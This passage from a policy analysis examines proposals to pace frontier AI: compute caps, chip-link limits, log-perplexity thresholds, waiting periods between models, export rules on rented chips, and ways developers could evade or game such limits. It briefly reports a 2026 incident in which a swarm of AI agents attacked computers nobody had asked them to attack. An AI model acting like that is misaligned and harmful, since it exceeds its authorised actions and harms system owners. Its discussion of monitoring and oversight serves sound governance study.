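| Links between chips | Networking cap described by Sastry and colleagues | Chip makers, through the design | Chips can't form a large, fast cluster |
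| Quality of the pretrained model | OpenAI's log-perplexity limits | Developers, by agreement | Developers wait for better ways to monitor AI |
| Time between models | Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days | US government, under a new law | The new model can't help to build its successor |
| Time between models | Anthropic's 14-day trial | Anthropic | The same, with an exception for safety work |

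### Limits on training and on running

Aguirre wants hard caps on the compute used to train an AI system and the compute used to run it. The training cap would limit how powerful a system becomes, and the operating cap would limit how quickly it acts. He hopes to prevent AI that matches or exceeds the best people in autonomy, breadth and intelligence all at once. He would still allow powerful tools that lack this combination, as long as people can control them.

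Aguirre would write the caps into law and also build them into AI chips, much as phone makers build in security features. He thinks this is feasible because only a handful of companies make the chips. But making hardware that its owner can't alter is still an unsolved problem, so a legal cap would probably have to come first. He also proposes strict liability for harm from the most dangerous systems, and would shield developers of more limited systems from it. That would give companies a reason to stay well below the cap.

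The next table shows how tight a training cap might be by treating three round numbers as if they were caps. From lowest to highest, they are the European threshold, the American threshold, and ten times the American threshold.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 | Share of 10^27 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% | 3% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% | 38% | 4% |
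| GPT-4.5 (estimate) | 1.2 to 5.6 × 10^26 | 1,200–5,600% | 120–560% | 12–56% |

A cap of 10^25 FLOP would have stopped the training of Llama 3.1 405B about a quarter of the way through. Meta would still have had a usable checkpoint from that point, though it would have been weaker than the finished model.

The counting rules matter much more for a cap than for a threshold. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would allow the earlier hypothetical project with a teacher model under two of the four sets of rules and forbid it under the other two. The cap would be even tighter under Aguirre's own method, which also counts the models used to produce the training data.

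An operating cap would limit computation per second, measured in FLOP/s. Llama 3.1 405B needs about 8 × 10^11 FLOP to generate a token, so a hypothetical cap of 10^16 FLOP/s would let it generate about 12,000 tokens per second, far more than anyone can read. But a service that gave a billion answers a day, averaging 500 tokens each, would need about 4.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, nearly 500 times the cap.

A regulator would therefore have to decide what counts as one system. If the cap covered the whole service, it would mainly limit the number of customers. If it covered each copy separately, a developer could run thousands of copies that work together. Cooperation between copies is a realistic concern. Amodei (2026) recounts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers in the summer of 2026 that nobody had asked them to attack.

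### Limits on the links between chips

Sastry and colleagues describe a compute cap that would let each chip exchange data quickly with only a limited number of others. Owners could still use the chips for smaller jobs, including most inference, but could not easily use them for frontier training, which needs thousands of chips working together.

Suppose each chip had fast links to 127 others but could send data outside that group at only 1 gigabit per second. The 16,384 chips that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B would then form 128 groups. Each group could hold a full copy of the model and train on part of every batch, but the groups would have to combine their corrections to the weights before the next step. In a 16-bit format, each chip's share of the corrections is 6.3 GB, which takes about 50 seconds to send. A step of the real run took about 7 seconds. At 50 seconds per step, the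 training would have taken more than 18 months instead of 78 days.

A developer could recover some of the lost time by compressing the corrections or combining them less often, though this usually makes the model somewhat worse. The cap also would not change existing chips.

A legal limit on the size of a cluster would slow training in a similar way. With 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, a developer would need about 290 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and eight years to reach 10^26. Neither kind of limit caps total training compute, but few companies would spend eight years training a model that would be outdated long before it was finished.

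### A limit on how well a model predicts text

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers measure and limit the quality of their pretrained models. In his essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he recommends log-perplexity as the common measure.

To calculate log-perplexity, a developer gives the model a text it hasn't seen in training and records the probability p that the model assigned to each token that actually came next. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over all the tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would score about 0.69, and one that gave every correct token 100% would score 0.

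The next table gives Pachocki's figures. The third column converts them into a typical probability (the geometric mean) for the correct token, assuming he uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What Pachocki associates with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
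| Recent models | Below 0.8 | Over 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| Model used on open mathematical problems | About 0.76 | 47% | "Groundbreaking" results |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Further capabilities that nobody can yet specify |

The differences look small, but they are averages over many tokens, most of which are probably easy to predict. The test text is OpenAI's internal codebase. Pachocki chose it because OpenAI relies most on those scores, though he concedes that predicting code is a poor guide to older models such as GPT-2.

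He uses this measure mainly because he sees pretraining as the source of a model's abilities, with later methods such as reinforcement learning mostly drawing out what the model has already acquired. Ordinary tests also become too easy as models improve. The tests that developers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were too easy by the time of GPT-4, while OpenAI has been able to track the same basic quantity for years.

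Pachocki also worries about what will happen when AI starts to improve pretraining. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year when the model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 suddenly began to solve them in quick succession. He thinks a similar run of discoveries in pretraining methods is conceivable as soon as 2027, and doubts that research on monitoring and alignment would keep up. Log-perplexity would measure the resulting improvement however much of the research AI had done.

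Developers would first commit not to go beyond a limit, based on log-perplexity and other measurements, until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. They would then agree on the next limit. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which looks for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

He doesn't give a number for the first limit. He expects new capabilities in the range from 0.68 to 0.70, and he wants developers to have shared ways of testing such models by the time anyone first uses them. The essay also doesn't say how to measure the milestone or who would verify it, a gap that Reuters pointed out, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

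A developer could at least comply with this kind of limit easily during a training run. The score improves gradually, so the developer could test each checkpoint and stop before the model reached the limit.

### Problems with log-perplexity

Pachocki concedes four weaknesses. One is that developers use different test texts and training data, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Different tokenisers make this worse, as thezvi points out. Suppose two models predict the same text equally well, but the first model's tokens average 4 bytes and the second's average 5. The longer tokens are harder to predict because each contains more text, so if the first model scores 0.80, the second will score 1.00. This difference comes entirely from the tokeniser, and it is slightly larger than the gap between GPT-3.5 and OpenAI's recent models.

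Dividing the score by the number of bytes in each token would correct for this. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, suggested such a measure, bits per byte, when he supported OpenAI's proposal. He also reported a score of 0.819 for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Those two scores are comparable because Microsoft uses the same tokeniser as OpenAI and OpenAI let it use the same test text, but most competitors use a different tokeniser and don't have access to the text.

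Log-perplexity also misses progress after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning makes models much more capable without improving their score. thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, differ little in OpenAI's own figures. A limit slightly stricter than GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed GPT-5.2, even though GPT-5.2 could do a great deal that GPT-4 couldn't.

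Log-perplexity also doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. Pachocki expects improvements in it to lead to new abilities, but can't say which. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting frontier AI development, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. A developer setting a limit would likewise have to guess which capabilities it would allow.

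The last weakness is that nobody knows the lowest possible score. Even a perfect model could not predict all of a text. If the lowest possible score on OpenAI's test text were 0.60, an improvement from 1.00 to 0.90 would remove a quarter of the avoidable error, while one from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half. Pachocki accepts that small gains near the minimum will represent larger leaps in intelligence. Limits set at equal intervals would therefore permit bigger and bigger jumps in intelligence.

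Developers normally try to get the lowest score they can on the test, but a company close to a limit would benefit from a higher one. If the test text were computer code, the company could train on less code and use the compute for biology or military planning. Further training on chat can also raise the score, so an inspector would need access to the pretrained model before the developer modified it. Using several secret test texts on different subjects would make both ways of raising the score harder.

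Outside reactions were mostly favourable, with reservations. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, called perplexity a natural measure for tracking progress and setting limits. One of her colleagues, writing in a personal capacity, wasn't sure it was exactly the right measure but preferred it to compute alone, since much of the recent progress seems to come from using compute more efficiently. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's graph could be an artefact of how the company took its measurements.

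The graph shows steep progress in 2026. Pachocki attributes it mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and less to automation, although AI has already helped design the most recent models.

Anthropic has not published comparable scores. thezvi complains that it prefers tests of capabilities but hasn't named a specific alternative. He adds that Anthropic may have a legal reason to stay silent until mid-December, because American securities law restricts what a company can publish shortly after going public.

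### A limit relative to people

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published *People must remain in control of the future* eight days after Pachocki's essay. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits they propose could therefore rise as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable.

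The proposed test for the first threshold is whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI's reason is that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. It also wants the standards to allow for different technical approaches, and accepts that applying the standards will require some judgement.

Altman and Brockman describe perplexity as the "closest approximation of model IQ". It can rank two pretrained models, but it can't show how far either is ahead of people, because human intelligence has no log-perplexity score. A limit relative to people would need other tests that both people and models could take, and their statement doesn't include any. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

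### A waiting period between models

In his essay of the same day, Amodei proposes limiting how quickly one model can help create the next. He is most concerned about full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. He thinks today's models can't do this but future ones may be able to soon.

One proposal is for Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for each new frontier model. During that time, the developer couldn't use the model to make future frontier models more capable, so people would have time to study it first. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that a qualified agency could extend the period, and that Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

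Anthropic is trying out a shorter delay. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research to improve the capabilities of later models. Work on alignment and security is exempt. The company may lengthen the period over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

The effect of a waiting period depends on how quickly AI can build a successor. The next table shows how many generations a developer could produce each year if no work on a new model could start until the previous one was allowed to help.

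| Time to build a successor | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 5 days | 73.0 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 3.8 |

In the top row, the 14-day wait makes little difference, and it would make even less in practice because staff and older models would keep working during the wait. In the bottom row, the 90-day wait cuts 73 generations a year to fewer than four. A waiting period therefore slows a runaway process much more than it slows research at its present speed. It doesn't limit how much better each generation can be.

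In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14 days inadequate. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI is six generations away from the level that worries him. At 14 days per generation, the total would be 84 days. Amodei's recommended period would bring the total to between 360 and 540 days, but Häggström thinks developers should stop altogether.

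A law would also need to define what counts as a new model. A developer that trained one model continuously could argue that no single update had advanced the frontier. It could also present capability research as safety research. Tech Trenches objects that, in the 14-day trial, Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work.

Compliance with a speed limit is harder to check than compliance with a cap on total training compute. Amodei's September essay modeled a speed limit on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* replies that those talks capped missiles, which satellites could count, whereas nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside.

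That is mostly right, even though sensors on chips can distinguish training from inference in the laboratory. A model that writes code for its successor is doing inference, just as it does when it writes code for a customer. An inspector would need access to the developer's logs, and probably to its staff, to find out what the code was for.

Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, has also argued for keeping people in control through better monitoring. In *Being Against Handoverism*, thezvi writes that Barak's approach would need a cap on the rate of progress, and that he doesn't know a good way to set or implement one.

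### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has also moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei says the delay is because the company wants a higher standard of security and alignment for its next generation, and denies that any incident was the cause. The delay will be longer if he isn't satisfied with the company's progress by January. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

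The company continued smaller research projects on capabilities, which will make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Dozens of engineers who had been improving capabilities moved to compliance, security, monitoring and safeguards, and Anthropic was transferring more than 100 other employees.

Outsiders can't confirm the length of the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when pretraining begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready. The newsletter accepts that the schedule probably changed, because the October prospectus put the delay at more than a month and a false statement there would carry legal risk. But a prospectus can't establish whether the run would have started in November.

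METR might be able to confirm a training delay without publishing the developer's schedule, if it saw the schedule before and after the change. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and Amodei considers outside evaluators essential for verifying any promise to slow down. But thezvi doubts that evaluators have received the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

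The delay may also have had little effect on competitors. Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, a company that slows down alone could soon lose its influence over the others.

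### Redirecting resources

The transfer of engineers at Anthropic fits the view of Tim Fist and Saif Khan, two technology-policy researchers, who think any pacing should redirect resources rather than cut them. A simple compute cap could leave chips idle or shift them to less useful work, while a reallocation rule would let a developer keep all its chips but require it to use more of them for safety.

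In Dean and Larsen's sample disclosure, 64% of the company's compute goes to making models more capable. A rule that moved a quarter of that compute to safety would shift 16% of the company's total and leave 48% for capabilities. The company could still serve as many customers as before, so it would lose less revenue than if its total compute were cut.

Such a rule needs an agreed definition of safety work, which has already caused trouble in compute accounting. It also needs enough useful safety research to occupy the chips and people. Amodei now thinks there is plenty. In his September essay, he argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He thinks an extra year or two with current models could greatly reduce the risk.

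### Can competitors agree to slow down?

American antitrust law makes joint limits harder to arrange because it restricts agreements between competitors that reduce competition, including agreements to produce less. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promised one another not to train a model with a log-perplexity below 0.70, each would be agreeing not to improve its product beyond a certain point. They could argue that the agreement protected the public, but a court might not accept this.

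Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. He suggested governments could help arrange the discussions and grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*.

Altman thinks companies can begin without waiting for an exemption or new legislation, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. For example, OpenAI now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that the work is safe, before any reinforcement learning run it expects to improve a frontier model substantially. He also thinks talks about perplexity might fit within the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which developers agreed to establish safety standards.

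The two positions are partly compatible. A company can publish its scores, write safety cases or delay a model without making an agreement with a competitor. The legal risk is much greater when companies agree on a common limit or hold back only if the others do. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's first pledge to slow down, in June, applied only if every rival did the same, and doubts that the company would ever have had to keep it.

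A waiting period set by Congress would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because each company would be following a law rather than a deal with its competitors. It would also bind companies that refused to join a voluntary agreement.

Other critics distrust legislation because of who would write and enforce it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but doesn't address how to align the officials who would control it. He also expects the large developers to write the rules and shut out newcomers. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries tend to acquire regulation for their own benefit.

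A waiting period that applied only to frontier models would not burden a start-up until it built one. An antitrust exemption is more open to Le Pogam's objection, because it would let the largest developers meet to decide how fast they should compete. A government could reduce that danger by sending officials to the meetings and limiting the exemption to safety standards, excluding prices, customers and release dates.

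## Would a cap on compute hold back AI progress?

Better training methods let a developer get the same result from less compute. A fixed cap on training runs, such as 10^26 FLOP, would therefore allow more capable models every year, even if everyone obeyed it. Estimates of this gain in efficiency range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

### How quickly does the same result get cheaper?

The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, compared language models from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the compute a model needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, with a 90% interval of five to 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.8-fold a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3.

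Epoch AI's researchers later estimated a rate of about 6-fold a year, using scores from many tests placed on a common scale. Test scores also reflect improvements in post-training, which a measure of text prediction mostly misses.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, estimated the rate of "catch-up" progress at 16-fold to 60-fold. This is how fast the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability falls. Followers can improve faster than leaders because they can copy published methods and train on the leaders' outputs. If a cap covered everyone, nobody would have a larger model to copy from, so the catch-up rate is a better guide to how soon small developers could match today's best models than to how quickly the best capped model would improve.

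The next table applies these rates to a cap of 10^26 FLOP. The second column gives the compute a developer would need with today's methods to match what a run at the cap could achieve in two years. The third shows how low the cap would have to be by then to keep models at today's level. The last column assumes that, without a cap, the compute used in the largest runs would keep growing fivefold a year.

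| Efficiency gain per year | Worth of 10^26 FLOP after two years | Cap needed to hold ability steady | Years under the cap to match one year without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3-fold | 9 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.5 |
| 6-fold | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.9 |
| 16-fold | 2.6 × 10^28 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 1.6 |
| 60-fold | 3.6 × 10^29 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 1.4 |

If training methods became 16 times more efficient each year, a cap meant to freeze AI abilities would have to fall within two years to about the compute used to train Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. A hundred H100s at 40% utilisation could finish such a run in less than four months, and no inspector could find every cluster of that size. A cap meant only to slow progress would work better. Even at the fastest rate of improvement, a capped developer would need about 17 months to make the progress that normally takes a year, provided that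 methods kept improving at the same rate under the cap.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions had produced the estimated 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency from 2012 to 2023. They removed or replaced important inventions one at a time in small models and found that these accounted for a gain of less than 10-fold. Other inventions, which they surveyed in the literature, accounted for less than another 10-fold, bringing the total to less than 100-fold.

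Much of the missing gain came from improvements whose value depends on scale. The largest was the move from LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grew with compute because its loss fell faster than the LSTM's. After allowing for scale, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a 6,930-fold gain.

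A new method's advantage over an old one can grow with compute, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the two methods do equally well at 10^18 FLOP. Above that, the avoidable part of the loss falls in proportion to C^−0.04 for the old method and C^−0.05 for the new one, where C is compute. To match the new method at compute C, the old method then needs (C/10^18)^0.25 times as much compute, which is 10 times as much at 10^22 FLOP and 100 times as much at 10^26.

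If future improvements also depend on scale, a cap would reduce their benefit. A 100-fold gain over 11 years is only about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, a training run capped at 10^26 FLOP would, after two years, match what 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP can do now. But this is a speculative lower estimate. Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments far below 10^26 FLOP, and nobody knows whether another invention as important as the transformer is coming. Their results also concern pretraining, so they don't show that reasoning methods would improve slowly under a cap.

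### Does algorithmic research need large experiments?

Supporters of caps reply that researchers need compute to discover better methods. A method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so developers test it in a series of increasingly large models before they trust it. Known spending figures are consistent with this, since final training runs took only about a tenth of some developers' R&D compute.

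By the same figures, a cap on individual runs would leave the other nine-tenths of the compute unrestricted. A developer that couldn't start a larger run might even give the spare chips to its researchers. To slow the research, a cap would have to cover experiments as well.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tested how strict a compute cap would have to be to slow algorithmic progress. He estimated the compute used to develop each of 36 pretraining innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them would still have been possible if developers had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or to eight H100s. GPT-2's training took tens of thousands of times less compute than 10^26 FLOP. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic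 progress dramatically.

This is fairly strong evidence against relying on a cap to stop research, especially because it comes from an organisation that wants to stop that research. But the innovations weren't equally valuable, and the half that needed more compute may have contributed most of the gains. Compute requirements were also doubling each year among innovations that used significant resources. The estimates cover the work that produced each innovation, so they may leave out large tests that other developers ran before adopting it.

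AI systems that do research could change the balance between ideas and experiments. Economists describe it with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Take a simple model in which research output depends equally on compute and on research labour, human or artificial, and compute stays fixed:

| Increase in research labour | Output if elasticity is 2 | Output if elasticity is 0.5 |
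| --- | --- | --- |
| 10-fold | 4.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 100-fold | 30 times | 1.98 times |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2 times |

A cap on total compute would be very effective at holding back AI progress if the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is below 1, because even millions of AI researchers would soon be waiting for experiments to finish. If the elasticity is above 1, those researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

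In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic calculation, labour and compute could replace each other fairly easily. When they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with frontier models, they found that researchers needed both. Neither result is secure, because the data cover only four companies over ten years, before AI did much of the research.

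Under the second version, capping the size of training runs without capping R&D compute could speed up some algorithmic research. If the largest permitted run stopped growing but developers kept buying chips, they could run more experiments close to the maximum size each year.

### Chinese developers and US chip controls

The experience of Chinese AI developers is the closest thing to a real test of a compute limit. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. By most estimates, Chinese developers have nevertheless stayed within about a year of the American leaders, partly because the restrictions had large gaps.

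Since October 2023, US rules had barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. As National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, the rules didn't expressly mention renting computing time on those chips, which left a gap. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips, and data centres there served Chinese customers.

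The US government also loosened its direct controls for a time, so the restrictions on Chinese companies were incomplete and changed over time. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, exporters could apply to ship some chips to China if the total for each product was no more than half of what American customers received.

### The rule on rented chips

The Commerce Department tried to close the rental gap on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), is meant to stop companies from China, Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes from training advanced models on American chips abroad. Suppliers need a licence to send covered chips to any overseas data centre that they know will provide "significant" computing power to these companies. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems,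 such as those of online shops and social media companies, because BIS doesn't see the same threat in them.

"Significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores about 15,800 in both BF16 (989 × 16) and FP8 (1,979 × 8), so changing the number format doesn't help anyone stay under the threshold. Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s.

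At 40% utilisation, that many H100s would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, just under the European threshold. They would need more than ten years to reach 10^26. The rule thus works somewhat like a cap on the rate of computing, though Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS will review licence applications case by case.

Several provisions make the rule harder to avoid:

- **Linked sites:** the threshold covers the combined capacity of data centres that share work and data as a unified whole.
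- **Middlemen:** it covers customers that train or provide models for a restricted company, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).
- **Changes of use:** a data centre that already has the chips needs permission before it starts providing restricted access above the threshold.
- **Missing information:** if a data centre won't say enough about its customers, the supplier has to treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

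The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Qualifying American companies are exempt but must report their shipments. Data centres that already served restricted customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

The rule is open to legal challenge for much the same reason as the June order on Anthropic's models, because BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity fell outside its export rules. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the agency had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access. BIS now maintains that the October 2023 rule already covered these rentals. If a court disagreed, Chinese companies could regain access without any change in policy.

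### Delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

Z.ai had hoped to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, by the end of 2026. An unnamed source told Reuters, in an article carried by The Standard, that they expect the new rule to push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Stronger safeguards against distillation had already contributed to the delay.

Moonshot is more exposed because it rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers. It has released a major model every six months since July 2025, and it expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas compute. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then arrive around mid-2027. Moonshot has reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for NVIDIA chips in Indonesia and is looking for capacity in Europe. It also plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors.

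These forecasts come from anonymous sources, and neither company has confirmed them. Some of the sources may want policymakers to believe that US policy is working, or that it is doing too much damage.

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail also vary. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a September estimate from Mozilla that open-weight models were three to six months behind the frontier, and suggests, without giving a calculation, that the gap may grow to nine. Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months compares GLM-5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5. Both models existed before the rule, so the estimate can't measure the rule's effect.

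The rule and the anti-distillation measures affected the same companies within a few months of each other, so it is hard to tell how much delay each caused. They also reinforce each other. A developer that can no longer learn from a competitor's answers needs more compute for its own experiments, just as compute becomes harder to rent. It might therefore not be meaningful to attribute part of a year's delay to chips and the rest to distillation.

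GLM-5.5's size is another possible cause of delay. It has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the recently released GLM-5.4, so it would probably take longer to train even with no new restrictions.

DeepSeek's progress may eventually help to separate the effects of the rule on rented chips from those of anti-distillation measures. The company is moving its software to Huawei's chips, so the rule should matter less to it, but it still faces anti-distillation measures. If DeepSeek slowed down as much as Moonshot, distillation would look like the more important cause. The comparison would be imperfect, because Huawei's chips are much slower. The Ascend 950DT can perform 2 quadrillion operations per second with 4-bit numbers, while Tom's Hardware gives 35 to 50 quadrillion for NVIDIA's Rubin.

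The shortage of chips also gives Chinese developers a reason to use them more efficiently. Z.ai claims that a new design lets GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models with 2 trillion to 3 trillion. If that is true, such efficiency gains would weaken a cap, but the claim comes from the company selling the model.

The Chinese case shows that restricting chips can delay particular models, probably by months. It is weaker evidence about a worldwide cap, because Chinese developers could learn which methods work from American companies that had no such limit. Under a worldwide cap, there would be no unrestricted companies to learn from.

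### Training spread over many sites

A developer could try to evade a cap on cluster size, or inspectors looking for large clusters, by dividing one training run among many small sites. A run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 8,000 H100s for a year at 40% utilisation. Those chips could be split among 11 sites of about 750 each. Each site would draw roughly a megawatt, far less than a leading AI data centre draws.

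As with a networking cap, the difficulty is the time chips need to exchange their corrections to the weights. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers published DiLoCo, a method that trains each group of chips separately for hundreds of steps before combining their results. With eight groups, it matched ordinary training while sending 500 times less data.

In the earlier example of a networking cap, exchanging Llama 3.1 405B's corrections took 50 seconds per step. A 500-fold reduction would cut that delay to a tenth of a second. But the DiLoCo experiments used models of at most 400 million parameters, a thousandth of Llama's size, and the example had 128 groups rather than DiLoCo's eight. Results usually get worse as the number of groups rises.

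Larger attempts have worked. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens using chips on three continents. That took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10^26. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the largest runs of this kind were about 1,000 times smaller than frontier runs but were growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both rates held, the gap would close in about five years, but they may not hold, since it is much easier to grow quickly from a small base.

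Big companies can train a model across several sites more easily, because they can connect their own sites with fast private cables. Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several data centres in 2023, so a limit on the size of each building would do little to stop it. The US rule includes a provision for linked sites, but it is unclear whether this would cover a customer that rented from several unrelated providers and combined the results once an hour.

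Spreading a training run across several sites doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs, so a cap on training compute could still work if regulators had a reliable chip registry. The cap would be much weaker if they relied on finding large buildings.

### What happens when a cap ends?

A temporary cap could lead to a jump later. If the largest runs would normally grow fivefold a year, a developer held at 10^26 FLOP for two years could go straight to 2.5 × 10^27 when the cap ended. This single 25-fold increase would replace two fivefold increases with time to study the models in between. Improvements that depend on scale would add to the jump. In the invented example of two methods, the new method's advantage would more than double over the same range.

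The jump requires developers to have the chips ready. They might, if the cap applied only to training runs and they kept buying chips to serve customers. Idle capacity may be building up under the US rule. According to Tom's Hardware, Bloomberg has reported excess computing capacity in South-East Asia. Somebody could presumably use it quickly if the restrictions were lifted.

But a long cap would also reduce demand for chips, and chipmakers would then build fewer factories. In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts looked for other technologies that had paused and then jumped back to their old trend, and found essentially none. A cap on AI would still differ from most pauses in technology if chipmakers kept producing AI's main input for other uses.

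Regulators could avoid most of the danger by raising the cap in steps. Two fivefold increases six months apart would reach the same level as one 25-fold increase and leave time to test the models in between. This would be politically difficult, since developers with idle chips would press for the whole increase at once.

### The costs of a cap

A cap would delay useful applications along with dangerous ones. On the 3-fold estimate, a tool that needed one more year of normal progress would arrive about 18 months late. This could matter a lot in medical research or software security, where people are already suffering harm that the tool might prevent. The delay would not affect every field. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure model, took roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP to train, so a cap of 10^26 would still allow scientific models trained with thousands of times more compute.

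Countries or companies outside the agreement would gain on those inside it. Suppose an outsider starts nine months behind, its training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, and everyone's methods improve threefold a year. It would catch up with the capped developers in about 15 months. Chinese developers probably couldn't sustain that growth under the present chip controls, so a cap on American companies would depend partly on those controls. But the controls also push Chinese developers towards domestic chips, which American regulators can't limit.

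A cap with exceptions would give a great deal of power to the body that grants them. That body could decide which company trains the most capable model in the world, and that company would have no legal competitor at the same level. The proposal to let only a multinational safety consortium exceed the cap is the clearest example of this problem.

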